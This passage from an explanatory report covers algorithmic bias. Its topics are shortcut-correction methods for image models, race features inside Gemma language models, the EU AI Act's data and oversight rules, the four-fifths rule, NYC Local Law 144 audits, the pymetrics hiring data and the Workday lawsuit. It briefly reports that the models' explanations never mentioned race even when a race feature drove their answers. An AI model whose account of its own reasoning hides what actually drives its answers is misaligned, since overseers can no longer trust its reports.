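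The study then compared correction methods. One was worst-group training, the method of Sagawa and colleagues described earlier. Another finds the shortcut's direction in the network's internal vectors, as is done for concept scores, and penalises the model for responding to it. Both require knowing which images contain the shortcut.

Counterfactual training does not need shortcut labels. A program edits each picture slightly until the model changes its answer. If making the watermark bolder changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", a person can see that the face has not changed. The edited picture then goes into the training data with its original label. The table gives average accuracy across the groups, with correct shortcut labels supplied to the two methods that need them. The first four rows show the versions in which both classes were biased.

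| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Worst-group training | Concept penalty | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital colour | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle maturity, size | 72.5% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

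Counterfactual training gave the best average in six of the nine cases, but no improvement on the tissue images when only one class was biased. Bender helped to develop the method, and the test favoured it by using a model trained on unbiased data, instead of a person, to judge the edited pictures. A hospital would need an expert who could recognise every false change.

With so little data, it is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Before correction, the model for the squares scored 97.5% on its validation images but 1.8% on the worst group in a large balanced test.

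### Features inside language models

A language model can describe its own reasoning, but the description is a poor guide to its biases. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. Researchers have therefore tried to read the model's internal values directly.

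One tool for explaining a model's decisions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. People or another model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels can be misleading. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

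In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, Ahsan and Wallace looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the patient notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers chose to look for race but did not tell the program to look for these associations.

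They then artificially increased this feature and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

However, the same features explained little of the bias in more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient's notes showed signs of a disease. The models' answers shifted slightly but significantly when the researchers changed the patient's stated race. Switching off all the race features they had identified changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five tests. In these tasks, race may be spread across many features and mixed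 with medical information.

A study of mortgage decisions found the opposite pattern, with fair answers and a racial signal inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. It approved 27.1% of the first group and 27.3% of the second, and its decision differed in only 22 pairs. They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two groups and added it to the vectors for white applicants:

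*h′ = h + αμ*

Here *h* is the original vector, *μ* the average difference and *α* the strength of the change. At a strength of 40, almost all of the 32 approvals the researchers tested became rejections in some of the middle layers. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. Yet the researchers found no feature for race when they searched four layers with sparse autoencoders. A developer who relied on the autoencoders would have concluded that the signal was absent.

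The experiment does not show that the model discriminates. A change 40 times the average difference is far larger than anything a name produces, and the matched applications suggest the model ignored the names. Such a signal could still matter if the prompt changed, as race did in the hiring tests of Karvonen and Marks. Their edit to the models' internal vectors worked only because they had chosen race and sex in advance, so they could not have used it against a bias nobody had thought of.

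## Do legally required audits and human oversight catch these errors?

Legally required audits can catch a gap in results between groups, but only if companies carry them out and auditors break the results down finely enough. Human oversight requirements protect less, because official overseers tend to miss the same errors as other reviewers. The European Union has the broadest rules on both, but its requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet.

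### Data quality in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the amended text on data, requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Developers must take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must suit the place and circumstances in which people will use the system.

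Several of these duties correspond to failures described earlier, though a developer could comply in good faith and still miss the problem.

| Earlier example | Duty in Article 10 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical cost as the label for medical need | State what the data are supposed to measure | Developers may believe that cost is a fair measure |
| Model that recognises the scanner | Use data suited to the setting | Nobody may know that the scanners differ |
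| Patrol records that steer later patrols | Look for bias where outputs affect later inputs | Residents' reports may be biased too |
| Doctors who miss a disease in one group | Make the data as free of errors as possible | The wrong labels look correct |

Article 10 sets a better standard than an ordinary held-out test because it requires developers to compare the data with the intended use. But it does not specify a method, sample size or maximum error rate, and it does not require a test on data from another source.

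### Sensitive data and the new dates

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a developer has to know who belongs to each group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out an exception in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

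The Act previously allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. The exception now also covers organisations that use such systems, as well as developers and users of other AI, but it does not require them to look for bias. An employer that has bought a hiring tool could therefore use its applicants' ethnicity to test the tool.

Two of the conditions could hinder later checks. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to find out whether the bias has returned. The company is also not allowed to share the data with other parties, which could make independent research harder.

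The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For these products, the Commission can limit particular duties where the existing law protects people at least as well.

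Companies can generally keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as they do not significantly change its design. A hiring system with an undetected bias could therefore stay on sale for years without the examination that Article 10 requires.

### The four-fifths rule

There are no results yet by which to judge Article 10, but American rules on hiring have a longer record. US regulators use a numerical test that compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain. If *s* is a group's selection rate and *s₁* is the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio is

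*r = s / s₁*

A ratio below 0.8 counts as a substantial difference, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The difference must also be statistically significant:

*z = (s₁ − s) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n₁)] ≥ 1.96*

Here *n* and *n₁* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A hiring process that meets both conditions shows adverse impact.

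Suppose an employer selects 18 of 30 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.67, but *z* is only 1.55, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is the same but *z* is 2.83, and the process shows adverse impact.

This test can be applied without knowing who would have done the job well, so selective labels are no obstacle. For the same reason, it does not measure whether decisions were good. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. The result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects the second group ten times as often.

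Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need. It is also uncertain whether federal agencies will keep enforcing the rule. A 2025 executive order called this kind of liability into question, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

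### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to have hiring tools audited with a similar calculation. *Null Compliance* describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias. The audit must take place within the year before the employer uses the tool, according to the DCWP's (2023) presentation to auditors. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

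The law requires an audit but sets no ratio that a tool must reach. *Null Compliance* (2024) also points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. A tool could unfairly reject older or disabled applicants and still show no disparity in its audit.

Employers also have some discretion over whether the law covers them. An employer that decides its tool plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply publishes nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no such tool or one that ignores the law.

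The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In its review, published in December 2025, the office called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office criticised how the city department responsible for enforcement handled complaints, and found the department's compliance checks inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 cases of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department found one. The department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

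These figures measure compliance with the law, so they do not show how many of the tools were biased. But without an audit, nobody calculates the ratios.

Enforcement may now be improving. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits without changing what they measure.

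### Four million applications to 1,746 positions

How much an audit misses can depend on whether the auditor combines data from different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider them further because each position attracted about 2,400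 applications.

Bommasani and colleagues first calculated the selection rates for all positions together, then tested each position separately. They included a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The last column corrects for the number of tests, which should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
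|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every group passes in the pooled figures, but about 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after the correction. Those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black people. If the classifiers had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended. The average gap in those positions was about 29 percentage points, compared with less than six in the pooled figures. For Asian applicants, 14.7% of applications went to positions with adverse impact, and recommending them at the same rate as the most selected group would have added 29,320 recommendations.

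Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of these gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but eight of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, both based on ten or fewer positions.

US guidelines apply the test to each job, because regulators designed it to find discrimination by a single employer. But the city's guidance on Local Law 144 lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine that data. An audit that did the same would have reported the ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had also used combined figures when they reported no differences that would call for scrutiny.

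Pymetrics had tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. In a study pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process did include a constraint to limit adverse impact. A model can pass such a check and still show adverse impact later if the applicants differ from the people in the test data. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish that this happened.

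They also did not test how much of the gap came from the training data. If most of a company's current employees in a role belong to one group, and that group tends to play the games differently, a classifier could learn to prefer that group's style of play. This explanation is plausible because applicants' names and résumés played no part in the scores. But the study compares only outcomes and doesn't measure how well the applicants would have done the job. Some of the gaps could reflect real differences in suitability, and some decisions could be bad even where the rates are equal.

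Only 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total harm, because they could not count affected people whose race was unknown and could not test positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who do not. The results also come from one vendor that used games, and a tool that reads résumés may behave differently.

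### Applicants rejected everywhere

The same records also show how often people were rejected for every position they applied to, which an audit of one employer could not. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate and also found far more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict.

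When two employers shared a model, an applicant to both received the same score twice. The researchers found 42 shared models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, the employers used different models but the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. An applicant who scored badly on one model was likely to score badly on others.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the number expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers called applicants back, and because the researchers had to treat similar résumés as one person.

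They then asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. But in a simulation where people applied only to jobs related to their real choices, each person had to submit 25 applications before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

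The four-fifths rule cannot detect this problem, because the people rejected everywhere may have no race or sex in common. Finding them requires records of the same person's applications to several employers, which usually only the vendor has. It is unknown whether the repeated rejections were mistakes, since people who did badly in the games may have been less suited to many of the jobs.

### Mobley v. Workday

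Applicants who suspect such a pattern can sue, and one case could make software vendors liable as well as employers. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose human resources software screens applicants for other companies. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Mobley accuses Workday's algorithm of discriminating against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The audits that New York City requires do not cover age or disability.

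Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" because it could expose the California company to the laws of all 50 states. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must face the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated.

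In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to disclose records that an applicant never sees. But a lawsuit starts only after someone suspects discrimination, and this one has already taken three years. Audits could reveal a problem sooner if regulators required them to cover the right groups and positions.

### Human oversight and false assurance

The AI Act also relies on people to catch errors while systems are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

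Awareness did not reliably protect human reviewers in the experiments, and the power to overrule a system does not help someone who sees nothing wrong with its output.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 30% of false matches, both will miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 30% if they miss the same ones. Both people often miss errors that come from biased data, like the second doctor in the earlier example who repeats the first doctor's mistakes.

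Critics therefore worry that oversight rules give false assurance. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. If a company tests a system less thoroughly because a person will review its decisions, the rule could leave people worse protected than before. The reviewer may also be blamed for errors that nobody in that position could have noticed.

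The AI Act already partly addresses this criticism. Under the Act, oversight is meant to protect against risks that remain after developers have met the other requirements, so a company cannot lawfully use a reviewer instead of examining its data. Someone also has to be able to switch a system off when an audit finds a fault. The evidence against human oversight concerns people's ability to find errors in individual cases, and is no reason to remove their power to act on errors others have found. Overseers would be more useful if they regularly saw figures such as approval rates by group. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, and this duty could arguably include showing them such figures.

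The evidence for better audits is stronger. Testing each pymetrics position separately required no new data, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors do it routinely. But more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few Black applicants of known race to test, and dividing applicants by sex and age as well would leave even fewer in each group.

The other obstacle is limited access to data. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily and had no power to veto the findings, which is unusual. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms, and that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. With such access, outsiders could measure gaps between groups and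 identify people who were rejected everywhere, but they could not tell whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.
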